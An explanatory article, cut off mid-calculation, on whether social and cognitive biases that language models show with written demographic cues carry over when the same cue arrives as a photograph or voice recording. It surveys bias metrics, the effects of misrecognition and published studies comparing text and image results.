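# Does a Bias Measured in Text Carry Over When the Same Cue Arrives as an Image or a Voice?

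## What does it mean for a bias to carry over from text to images or sound?

A language model can receive information about a person as text, an image or sound. Suppose an employer asks a model whether "logical" or "emotional" better fits a job applicant. The employer could describe the applicant as "a woman", or replace that description with her photograph or a recording of her voice. The applicant and the question stay the same. If the model picks "emotional" more often for her than for a comparable man when given only the written description, does it also do so when given the photograph or the recording?

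A bias carries over when it appears with a written cue and also appears, in the same direction, when the cue is shown or spoken. The cue is the part of the input that signals the attribute being tested, in this case the applicant's gender. The modality is the form of the input, which can be text, image or audio. "Bias" here means a systematic difference in answers that comes from the cue alone, whether or not that difference is unfair or irrational.

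The phrase "a woman" is an explicit cue because it names the attribute. A face or a voice is an implicit cue because the model has to infer the attribute from it, as it would from a first name or a dialect. The three requests therefore differ in more than modality, so deciding when a word, a face and a voice count as the same cue takes some care.

### How a picture or a voice reaches a language model

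A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, and uses the whole sequence of vectors to predict which token is likely to come next. A photograph contains no tokens to look up, so a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, has two extra parts in front of the language model.

The image first goes through an encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into a sequence of vectors, roughly one for each small patch of the picture. In the notation of *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), the encoder produces L vectors of length d_vision. To make them fit the language model, a connecting layer then maps them into the space of the model's word vectors, which have length d_text. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors in Qwen 2.5 VL, one of Alibaba's open models,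 are then "simply put in the context of the language model", as word vectors would be. The language model, called the backbone, processes the picture and prompt together and answers in text.

Most vision-language models follow this general pattern, according to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025), though the details vary. For example, in the newer model described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connecting layer merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one, and additional connecting layers feed image information directly into the first three layers of the backbone.

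The Qwen3-VL developers started from an existing encoder and text backbone. They first froze both and trained only the layer connecting them, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. They then trained all the parts together on a mixture of image data and plain text. The backbone had therefore learned what tends to go with the word "woman" before it processed any photographs of women. Whether a photograph of a woman triggers the same associations depends on how the encoder and the connecting layer represent it, and on what the joint training changed.

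Systems can handle speech in two ways. *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the simpler design as a pipeline, in which a speech recognizer writes a transcript, a language model answers it, and a synthesizer turns the answer back into speech. The language model receives no audio, so pitch, timbre and tone are lost. If a man and a woman speak the same sentence and the recognizer transcribes both correctly, the model receives identical inputs, and the voice cannot make a difference. The voice could matter only through transcription errors, and *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that speech recognizers perform unequally across demographic groups.

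A speech language model takes in audio directly, without a transcript. In one current system, described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), software first converts the sound wave into a chart of how much energy it carries in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new reading every 10 milliseconds. An encoder then compresses this chart sixteenfold, so each output vector covers about 160 milliseconds of sound. Four seconds of speech become about 25 vectors, which join any text and images in a single sequence for the backbone. These vectors can retain information about the speaker's pitch, but that information may not affect the model's output. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) reports that some speech language models behave much like systems that transcribe first, even though they receive the audio.

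### Stereotypes, anchors, frames and primes

The best-studied biases of this kind are stereotypes, which are shared beliefs about a group. *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?* counts beliefs about attributes, personality traits and abilities as gender stereotypes, such as the belief that men are assertive and women caring. *Comparing Prescriptive and Descriptive Gender Stereotypes About Children, Adults, and the Elderly* distinguishes stereotypes about what men and women typically do from stereotypes about what they should do. The choice between "logical" and "emotional" for the job applicant involves beliefs about what people are typically like. A model's answers are stereotyped if they follow such a belief when only the cue differs between people.

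Anchoring occurs when a number pulls a later estimate toward it. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, give an example from management. A model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company and decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The control prompt asks only for that share, while the treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The 87% carries no information about the right share, so the model has anchored if its answer moves toward that number. The cue here is a number and doesn't involve anyone's identity.

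Framing is a change in preference when the same options are described in different words. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the cautious program would save 200 people, 72% chose it. In a second group, who read that 400 people would die under that program, which is the same outcome, only 22% chose it.

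Priming is a looser term. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, describe it as a wide range of changes in perception, judgment and behavior that follow a fairly slight exposure to words, pictures or other stimuli. For example, people recognize "nurse" as a word more quickly if they have just read "doctor". Such effects have replicated many times, but claims that a few words can change people's goals or social behavior have often failed to replicate. It is therefore not always clear what a model would have to do to show human-like priming.

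Alignment training can affect all of these. In pretraining, a model learns to predict human-written text and can pick up the writers' associations. Alignment training comes afterwards and shapes how the model behaves, including what it declines to say. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on written instructions with suitable responses, and they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training favors the kind they prefer. A model trained this way might reply to the employer that gender is no basis for choosing either word. But the people involved in this training can also introduce bias, and Malberg and colleagues mention both methods among the likely ways human biases get into models.

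### The bias gap

To compare modalities one needs a number. Take an invented model and put the "logical" or "emotional" question to it about 100 men and 100 women, with written descriptions that differ only in gender. It answers "logical" for 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The bias gap is the difference in a model's answers between two versions of an input that differ only in the cue. Write p_m for the share of men who get "logical" and p_f for the share of women. The gap as a difference in proportions is then:

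p_m − p_f = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

The other common measure is the log odds ratio. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. For men the odds of "logical" are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and for women they are 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Dividing one by the other gives 2.25, and the natural logarithm of that is the log odds ratio:

ln[(0.60/0.40) / (0.40/0.60)] = ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81

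On both measures, zero means no gap, a positive value means the answers follow the stereotype, and a negative value means they contradict it. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so swapping the men's and women's results turns 0.81 into −0.81.

Published formulas can look different and still be equivalent. Holtermann and colleagues compute the log odds ratio from raw counts. The odds ratio is the product of the two stereotypical counts divided by the product of the other two. For the invented model that is (60 × 60)/(40 × 40), which is again 2.25. For a task in which the model compares two speakers, they also use a second score, which is the share of women who get the female-coded word plus the share of men who get the male-coded word, minus one. With the same numbers it is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.20, the difference in proportions.

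The two measures can nonetheless disagree about whether a bias has grown. Suppose that with photographs the invented model answers "logical" for 95% of men and 80% of women. The difference in proportions has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15, while the log odds ratio has risen from 0.81 to about 1.56. Neither figure is a mistake. The difference in proportions tracks how many more men than women out of every hundred get the favorable word. The log odds ratio gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%, where a few percentage points change the odds a great deal. A change of modality can easily produce this situation, because photographs may push the model toward "logical" for everybody. It is safest to look at the underlying percentages before believing either measure. (The log odds ratio also has no finite value if one of the counts is zero, and analysts usually get round this by adding a small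 constant to every count.)

In anchoring tests, the model often answers with an amount, so the gap is the difference between its average answers with and without the anchor. If a model allocates 50% of a budget on average without the anchor and 70% with it, the gap is 20 percentage points.

### What can happen to the gap

Suppose again that the invented model has a gap of 0.20 in text, and an experimenter repeats the test with photographs. The result will fall into one of five categories, and the table gives an invented example of each.

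| With photographs, the bias | Men who get "logical" | Women who get "logical" | Difference in proportions | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| persists | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| strengthens | 70% | 35% | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| weakens | 54% | 46% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| vanishes | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| reverses | 45% | 55% | −0.10 | −0.40 |

A bias carries over from text if it keeps the same direction in images or sound, even if it gets stronger or weaker, but not if it vanishes or reverses. A model can also have no gap in text and a large one with photographs. This is not carry-over, but it may matter just as much to the person in the photograph, and a text test would not detect it.

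"Vanishes" is the hardest of these verdicts to support. With 100 answers for each gender, a measured gap of 0.08 has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so it is consistent with both no gap and the original gap of 0.20. A gap can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with fairness, such as the model failing to recognize the person's gender from the photograph or declining to answer.

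The claim that a bias carries over can also be ambiguous in another way. It can mean that the average gap is about the same in both modalities, or that the models with the largest gaps in text also have the largest gaps with images. Either can be true without the other. Suppose three models have gaps of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 in text, and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with photographs. The average is 0.20 in both cases, but the order is reversed, so a company that chose the first model for its small gap in text would have the most biased of the three for handling photographs. If the gaps with photographs were instead 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, the average would double, but the text test would still identify the least biased model.

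The same goes for the items in a test, such as the word pairs or occupations it asks about. A model might have a large gap on "lawyer" and none on "nurse" in text, and the opposite with photographs, without any change in its average. Someone who wants to know how much bias users will meet needs the average to carry over, but someone using a text test to choose between models, or to find the questions on which a model most needs correcting, needs the order to stay the same.

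### Why the answer matters in practice

Bias tests are easier to build in text than in images or sound. Malberg and colleagues wrote templates for 30 cognitive biases and had a language model fill in the gaps for 200 management scenarios, producing 30,000 tests, of which they checked 300 by hand. Changing the cue in such a test means changing a word or a number. An image or sound test needs photographs or recordings that match in everything except the cue, and these are harder to obtain. Holtermann and colleagues note that recordings of different groups of people speaking identical sentences are scarce.

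People also send photographs to these models and talk to them. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer side of ChatGPT at OpenAI, said in Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026) that 250 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users use its voice features each week. That count includes dictation, where the model may get only a transcript, so the number of people whose voice reaches a model is probably smaller. Holtermann and colleagues point out that voice access is especially useful to older people, people with limited literacy and people whose disabilities make typing difficult. They also note a difference that text tests don't capture, which is that speakers cannot easily hide what their voice reveals about their gender or age, though they could leave out those details when typing.

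## When do a word, a face and a voice count as the same cue?

Suppose the employer's model has a bias gap of 0.20 with the written words "a man" and "a woman", and a gap of 0.10 with photographs. A photograph of a woman differs from the words "a woman" in several ways, and any of them could have changed the gap, so the smaller gap doesn't by itself show that images weaken the bias.

| | The words "a woman" | A photograph of her | A recording of her voice |
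|---|---|---|---|
| How the cue signals gender | States it | Model has to infer it | Model has to infer it |
| How often the model gets it right | Usually | Depends on the model and the photograph | Depends on the model, and can be close to guessing |
| What else the cue conveys | Very little | Age, attractiveness, clothing, expression | Age, accent, emotion |
| How much the cue varies between women | Not at all | Every face is different | Every voice is different |
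| What else enters the model | Nothing | An image | A sound clip |

Most of these things can also vary within text, so experiments that use only written prompts give some idea of how much they matter.

### Cues for the same group disagree even in text

The largest such experiment is by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They started from 501 questions in which a user asks for advice, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, what salary to ask for, or whether an employer is breaking the law. The right answer never depends on the user's race or gender. They expanded these into about 14,400 questions and added cues of four types:

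- a name, in a note at the top of the prompt (for example, that the user is called Tyrone)
- an explicit description, in the same kind of note (for example, that the user is a Black male)
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group
- dialect, for which they rewrote the question itself in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak.

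This came to 14.8 million prompts, which they ran on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each question, the study measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave with no cue, then correlated these shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means that two cues move the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. The average correlation was about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group, and about 0.98 between the Black and White versions of the same cue. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the group did. Names and explicit descriptions agreed fairly well (0.84), and dialect agreed least with the rest (0.49).

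The correlation of 0.98 could hold even if the models treated Black and White users differently, because a correlation ignores constant differences. It would still be 1 if a model recommended $1,000 less to every Black user. Some of the agreement probably comes from things the two versions share, such as the extra note at the top of the prompt.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared the average answers for each group. They had nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of them, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count for gender was also eight. If the direction that most cues agree on is taken as correct, a test with only one cue would have got the direction wrong 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. (Dialect is a slightly awkward case here, because it has no White version. The comparison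 is with the original question in standard English.)

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models, and found correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because they correlated the models' answers rather than the shifts from a no-cue answer. A question that nearly always gets a "yes" will get one under every cue, which raises the correlation.

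Weeber and colleagues tested for differences between groups across 24 combinations of task and attribute, and the results depended on the cue. Explicit statements in the user's message produced a significant difference in 20 of them, but names in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) did so in only one. A researcher who had used only names would have reported almost no bias in the same models.

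### Neither explicit nor implicit cues are always stronger

Replacing the words "a woman" with a photograph of a woman replaces an explicit cue with an implicit one. The evidence doesn't show that explicit cues always produce smaller gaps, as they might if alignment training made models careful about named groups. A comparison of text with images therefore can't correct for the change by assuming that they do.

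Implicit cues don't even agree with each other. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the person in them seemed hireable. In one experiment Törnberg changed only the name in 211 biographical sketches. In the other, the same message appeared in standard English and in AAVE. The gap here is the share of "yes" answers for the Black version minus the share for the White or standard English version:

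| Question | Race signaled by | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person hireable? | Name | +0.031 |
| Is the person hireable? | Dialect | −0.305 |
| Is the tone professional? | Dialect | −0.774 |
| Is the speaker educated? | Dialect | −0.688 |

All 19 models favored Black names on hireability, and all 19 penalized the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias easiest for auditors to see, a lower score for a Black-sounding name. Another possible reason is that dialect does more than signal race. Törnberg varied the dialect by changing the wording, and a question about professional tone is about wording. That explanation works less well for hireability, because hireability is about the person, although a model might still rate an applicant lower for informal writing.

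Explicit cues can also be the stronger ones. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) described two writers to ten models. One version of the prompt named a writer's dialect, such as Bavarian, and the other included a passage written in that dialect. The models assigned the writers adjectives such as "educated" or "sloppy", or made decisions about them, such as which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

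Naming the dialect and writing in it both produced strong stereotypes, but naming it usually produced stronger ones. On the adjective task, the two differed significantly in 44 of 60 comparisons, and naming had the larger effect in 70% of those 44. On the decision task, naming had the larger effect in 88% of 52 comparisons. Standard German with random errors produced weaker stereotypes than real dialect on nearly every trait, so the models weren't just reacting to odd-looking text.

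Bui and colleagues point out that earlier studies of African American English found the opposite. Models showed little bias when the prompt named the group and much more when it used the dialect. One explanation they offer is that safety work has focused on racism and sexism and largely overlooked dialect, so it may have reduced models' bias in response to the word "Black" but not the word "Bavarian".

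The choice of cue can affect whether a model answers. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías found that two open models refused more often when a user said they were Black and less often when the user wrote in AAVE.

On some tasks, it also seems to make no difference whether a prompt states a person's race and sex or gives only a name. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked 17 models to assess patients' pain and decide on opioids, using both kinds of prompt. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Their estimates for pain ratings were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than one point on a ten-point scale, but their estimates for opioid decisions were less precise.

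### How misrecognition shrinks a gap

An implicit cue can trigger a stereotype about a group only if something in the model registers that the person belongs to that group. The recognition rate is how often a model correctly names the attribute a cue is meant to signal. Tonneau and colleagues measured it by asking three models to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 were right more than 99% of the time. When the cue was a Black-associated name, Llama 3.1 was right 5% to 11% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. When the cue was earlier conversations, all three models were right less than 2% of the time.

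Faces and voices usually reveal more about gender than a first name does about race, but systems still differ in how well they recognize it. *MERaLiON-GR* (2026) compares software built to recognize a speaker's gender with a general-purpose speech language model. On several sets of recordings, the specialized software was right more than 92% of the time, while the general model was right between 50% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

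The effect of such errors on the gap is easy to calculate if we assume that the model always recognizes gender from the written words, that it mistakes men for women as often as women for men, and that its answer depends only on the gender it assigns to the person, not on other details of the photograph.

Take the invented model again. In text, the share of men who get "logical" is p_m = 0.60 and the share of women is p_f = 0.40. Let r be the recognition rate with photographs. A fraction r of the men are classified correctly and get "logical" at the rate for men. The other 1 − r are mistaken for women and get it at the rate for women. The same happens to the women in reverse, so the expected shares are:

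men: r·p_m + (1 − r)·p_f

women: r·p_f + (1 − r)·p_m

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap with photographs:

image gap = (2r − 1)(p_m − p_f) = (2r − 1) × text gap

With r = 0.75, the share for men is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55 and the share for women is 0.45. The gap is 0.10, compared with 0.20 in text. It halves even though the model is right three times out of four, because the model treats each person it misclassifies as the other gender, which cancels out the effect of one person it classified correctly. With r = 0.95 the gap would be 0.18, and with r = 0.50 it would be zero.

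So the employer's gap might have fallen from 0.20 to 0.10 because the model misrecognized gender in some photographs, even if its associations with men and women were the same. If a later version had the same associations but recognized gender 95% of the time, most of the bias would come back. If the gap had instead stayed at 0.20 with photographs and a recognition rate of 0.75, something about the photographs would have to be adding to it, because misrecognition alone would have reduced it.

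### Where the formula fails

Unequal error rates are not a serious problem when there are only two groups. If the model recognizes men at a rate r_m and women at a rate r_f, the same calculation gives a gap of (r_m + r_f − 1) times the text gap, which is the original formula with r as the average of the two rates. A model that recognizes 95% of men but 55% of women would still show a gap of 0.10.

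With more than two groups, it matters which group a model mistakes a person for. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two models classified 73% to 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, and that models tended to classify Latino faces as White or Indian. If a model associates different things with each of these groups, the gap measured with Latino faces mixes its associations with White, Indian and Latino people. That gap could be larger or smaller than the gap in text, and a single recognition rate would not predict its size.

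A model may also put a person in no category. Suppose it correctly recognizes a fraction r of people and treats everyone else alike, whatever their gender. The people it doesn't recognize then neither add to the gap nor offset it, so the image gap is r times the text gap. With r = 0.75 and a text gap of 0.20, the image gap is 0.15, compared with 0.10 if the model assigned the other quarter to the wrong gender. GPT-5.2 may be closer to this case, since it usually answered "unknown" when Tonneau and colleagues gave it no cue.

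The assumption that behavior depends only on the category is harder to defend, though it has some support. Tonneau and colleagues compared the race a cue was meant to signal with the race the model inferred. Wherever the inferred race had a significant effect on the answers, that effect was larger than the effect of the intended race. For GPT-5.2, inferred race was associated with a difference of about $1,239 in recommended salary, compared with $238 for intended race.

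OLMo 2 is a clear exception. It never classified a user as Black from dialect, so the formula predicts that its associations with Black people would not produce a dialect gap. Yet its answers differed more between AAVE and standard English than either other model's did, so the dialect must have affected them in some other way. Similarly, a model might respond to long hair in an image or a high-pitched voice without classifying the person as a woman.

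The recognition rate, r, is also hard to measure. Researchers usually ask the model directly, but its answer about someone's race may not match whatever influences its salary advice. A model trained not to guess race from photographs would appear to have a very low r, even if race still affected its other answers.

### What else a face or a voice conveys

A photograph of a woman usually shows her age and how she dresses, which the words "a woman" leave out. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details affect models' judgments of a person. They generated 500 artificial faces and edited each one about 50 times, changing a single feature each time while trying to keep the person the same. Six vision-language models then chose between pairs of words for each image, such as "competent" or "incompetent".

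To compare attributes, Kolli and colleagues calculated how much the share of favorable answers varied between groups, as a standard deviation. It was 0.075 for age groups and 0.069 for body types, but only 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. Of the features they edited, clothing style had the largest effect, and about 15 features accounted for nearly 80% of the total variation. (The clothing edits needed full-body pictures, while the other images showed only head and shoulders, so some of that effect may come from the change of framing.)

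The attractiveness of the person in a photograph can also change a model's answers. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) gave seven open models photographs of 462 people, with and without a beauty filter. On average, the filter had a statistically significant effect on the answers in 86.2% of 91 scenarios, though this figure doesn't measure how large the effects were. Both versions of each photograph showed the same person in the same clothes and pose, so gender could not have caused the change.

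These effects are a problem for the employer's comparison if they are unevenly distributed between men and women. If the women in a set of photographs are younger or more formally dressed than the men, some of the measured gender gap will come from age or clothing. Gender had the weakest effect of the four attributes that Kolli and colleagues compared, so an imbalance wouldn't have to be large to hide a real gender gap or create a false one.

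Voices raise the same issue with emotion. In *WavBench* (2026), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, the speech language model Qwen3-Omni recognized emotion more accurately than the other tested models but was relatively weak on gender. GPT-4o Audio did well on emotion and badly on age and accent. If a model detects emotion better than gender, a small difference in how the speakers read their lines could outweigh the gender cue.

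### One phrase against many faces

A text test can use the words "a woman" for every female applicant, but a photograph has to show a particular woman. If an experimenter uses one photograph of a man and one of a woman and asks the model the same question 100 times about each, the 200 answers are about only two people. A gap between the man's and the woman's results may then reflect something peculiar to one of them rather than gender.

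Young and Matthews note that a test with only one name per group can't separate a model's response to the name from its response to the group. They used two names per group for one set of patients and ten for another. Faces differ from each other in many more ways than names do, so an image test is likely to need more faces per group than a text test needs names.

Even an average over many photographs may not match the phrase "a woman". The phrase doesn't specify race, so the model may assume one. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 classified nearly every user as White. A text test about "a woman" could therefore be a test about White women, while a varied set of photographs covers women of several races. A difference between the two results might then come from race rather than from the change to images.

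### The effect of having an image or sound at all

A photograph can change a model's answers even when what it shows is irrelevant. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language models whether phrases such as "kicked the bucket" were literal or figurative in 200 sentences. They added a picture of either the correct meaning or the wrong one, and told the models to decide from the sentence alone. The correct picture changed 20.5% of the answers and the wrong one 19.4%. Removing the instruction while keeping the picture changed only 11.6%.

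When the two pictures led to different answers, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of what the picture showed. Overall agreement with human judges stayed at around 54% with or without a picture, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the effect.

Adding silence to a written question can also change a model's answers. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, added five seconds of silent audio to written arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got 79.15% of them right with or without the silence, but about 10% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Phi-4-Multimodal, 13% of answers changed in this way.

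In a bias test, this kind of disturbance affects men and women alike, but it can still shrink the gap if it makes answers more random. Suppose that adding any photograph caused the invented model to answer a fifth of the questions at random. Those answers would show no gap, and the overall gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.16 even if the model recognized everyone's gender perfectly. An image could also push all the answers in one direction, as in the earlier example where photographs made "logical" more common for everybody. Neither study measured a bias gap, so they don't show which effect is more common when the picture is of a person.

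## Do stereotypes grow or shrink when a person is shown instead of described?

Studies disagree about whether models show more bias when they see a picture of a person than when they read a description. In one large experiment, racial gaps were smaller with faces than with words, but in another, a measure of racial bias was about 18 times as large with pictures. Refusals may explain much of the disagreement, because some studies counted them as unbiased answers. The studies also used different models and gave them different tasks.

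### Smaller gaps with faces

In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness and Offensiveness*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked four open models to predict how someone would rate the politeness or offensiveness of a text. The written version of the question named a race and a gender, as in "How would a White man rate the politeness of the following". In the visual version, the question was about the person in a photograph. The models had to choose one of five ratings, such as "not polite at all" or "very polite", without explaining their choice.

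The photographs showed 300 people from the Chicago Face Database, a collection of portraits whose subjects stated their own race. There were 50 men and 50 women from each of three groups (Asian, Black and White), all with neutral expressions. Kamruzzaman and Kim paired every face with 1,500 texts for each task, which produced 3.6 million answers across the four models.

With written labels, Google's Gemma 3 predicted "not polite at all" and "very offensive" far more often for Black people than for the other groups. With faces, the racial differences persisted but were much smaller. With labels, Gemma 3 also predicted "barely polite" more often for men than for women, but with faces this difference reversed. Kamruzzaman and Kim report distributions of ratings and significance tests for some pairs of groups, but no overall measure of how much the gaps shrank.

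One possible explanation is that the models failed to recognize race in the photographs, which would shrink a gap. Kamruzzaman and Kim checked this by asking each model to name the race of every person. Gemma 3 correctly identified 99% of the Black faces and 96% of the Asian faces. By the formula for misrecognition, those errors would reduce the gap between the two groups by only about 5%, so they can't explain the large change in Gemma 3. Misrecognition could matter more for LLaVA and Llama 3.2, which recognized only 79% and 76% of Black faces. All four models recognized only 7% to 32% of Latino faces, so Kamruzzaman and Kim left that group out of the main analysis. The result therefore applies only to groups that these models recognize fairly well.

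The wording of the question may be a better explanation. "How would a Black man rate this text?" invites a generalization about Black men, because the prompt gives no other information about him. A question about the person in a photograph is about an individual, and the model can answer it without using race.

Some gaps in this test may also reflect something other than stereotypes. If people from different groups rate texts differently, a model that predicted their ratings accurately would show a gap. But adding demographic information rarely brought the models' predictions closer to the ratings of real people from the group, so accuracy is probably not the main reason for the gaps.

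The two conditions also differed in how much the cue varied. To match the 50 faces in each group, Kamruzzaman and Kim repeated each written label, such as "Black woman", 50 times. The repeats aren't independent evidence, so the significance tests make the text results look more certain than they are.

### Larger gaps with pictures

*Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study used an image generator to make 1,350 portraits of students who differed in race, gender, family income, health and hobbies. In one test, GPT-4o sorted a student into one of two categories and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. In another, it could recommend one of two equally qualified students for an opportunity such as a scholarship, or refuse to choose.

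Each test produces an index from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no bias. Li and colleagues call the distance from 0.5 the severity of the bias, so it can be at most 0.5. They then compared the results for pictures with results for text descriptions:

| Attribute | Sorting, text | Sorting, pictures | Recommending, text | Recommending, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
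| Family income | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobbies | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

None of the text results differed significantly from zero. With pictures, the results for race, income and health were significant, but those for gender and hobbies were not. Li and colleagues conclude that pictures bypass the safeguards that GPT-4o learned from text, although the comparison doesn't test the effect of training.

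The main problem is that the paper doesn't give the text descriptions or explain how they were written. Li and colleagues instructed the image generator to suggest income through clothing and background, and hobbies through posture and accessories. In one example, a low-income student wears simple but neat clothes and may be holding a book. If the matching description just named the student's race, the picture gave the model much more information.

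For the recommendations, the researchers paired students who were supposed to differ in only one attribute. But an image generator may draw "low-income" differently for a Black student and a White student. Human reviewers looked for this kind of problem and removed some pictures for containing obvious stereotypes.

Refusals are another problem, because the recommendation index scores each refusal as 0.5, the same as perfect balance. Suppose that whenever GPT-4o makes a choice, it picks a student from the favored group 70% of the time. If it always chooses, the index is 0.70 and the severity is 0.20. If it refuses 95% of the time, the calculation is:

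index = 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.51

The severity is then only 0.01. These invented figures are close to the real ones for race (0.187 with pictures and 0.009 with text). GPT-4o could therefore have had the same preference in both conditions and refused less often when it saw pictures. Li and colleagues report only severities for this comparison, so we can't check whether this happened.

The sorting test has a different weakness. Its index depends on the model's stated confidence, and GPT-4o may state higher confidence about pictures than about descriptions for reasons unrelated to bias. Severity also doesn't capture the direction of a bias. A model that favored White students in text and Black students in pictures could get the same severity both times, so these figures can't show that a bias carried over.

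In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) have the user attach a photograph of themselves and ask for something unrelated, such as a short story about an imaginary person. Because the request never asks about the person in the photograph, there is nothing to refuse, and the researchers found no refusals in the five models they checked. If the character's job depends on whether the user looks male or female, the model must have used the photograph.

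All 20 models in the study showed some bias of this kind. For example, men's photographs led to more stories about mechanics, and women's photographs to more stories about nurses. To score a job, let n_m be the number of stories for male users in which it appears and n_f the number for female users. With two genders, the published formula simplifies to:

score = 100 × |n_m − n_f| / (n_m + n_f)

If 60 stories for men and 40 for women are about engineers, the score for "engineer" is 20. Hirota and colleagues average these scores separately for jobs, fields of study, personality traits, education and family situation.

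Hirota and colleagues made one comparison between text and photographs. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, scored 21.43 when users introduced themselves with a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman." Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from the same family, scored 27.32 with photographs. They suggest that a photograph may trigger stereotypes more effectively because it doesn't name the user's gender, but acknowledge that training on images may have made the second model more biased in general. Testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the written sentence would help separate these explanations, but they don't report that test.

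A difference of about six points isn't large compared with the differences between models. The older Qwen2-VL-7B scored 37.83 with photographs, about ten points more than its successor. The score may also depend on how varied the stories are. It gives every job equal weight, and a job that appears in only one story always scores 100. Unless the researchers excluded rare jobs, a model whose stories included a larger number of them could score higher without being more biased.

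### When a model can answer "unknown"

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a widely used set of about 58,000 written questions. Many describe two people without giving enough information to answer. In one example, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which one was the secretary. The correct answer is "unknown". A model is following a stereotype if it picks the woman when asked about the secretary and the man when asked about the board chair.

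In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) made a visual version of BBQ. They generated ten pictures for each of 12,640 scenarios about age, gender, appearance, wealth, race, religion and disability. In the text version, the model reads a story that names both people's groups. In the picture version, it sees the two people and can choose the person on the left, the person on the right or "unknown". The researchers tried to match the two people in each picture on age, gender and race, except where the question was about one of these.

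All 23 open models gave the correct answer, "unknown", less often with pictures than with text. The falls averaged 29 percentage points and ranged from 10 points for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model to 53 for InternVL3.5-38B. Larger Qwen2.5-VL models had smaller falls, but this did not hold across model families. The models identified the relevant attributes in the pictures 90% to 95% of the time, so failure to tell who was who generally doesn't explain their guesses.

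Fewer "unknown" answers don't necessarily mean more stereotyping, because a model could pick the left or right person at random. But Rezaei and colleagues also found that when models picked someone, about three-quarters of their choices followed the stereotype. A rough calculation shows how the two results combine. Suppose a model answers "unknown" 90% of the time in text and 61% of the time with pictures, and three-quarters of its other answers are stereotyped in both cases. The share of stereotyped answers minus the share of counter-stereotyped answers is then:

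text: 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.05

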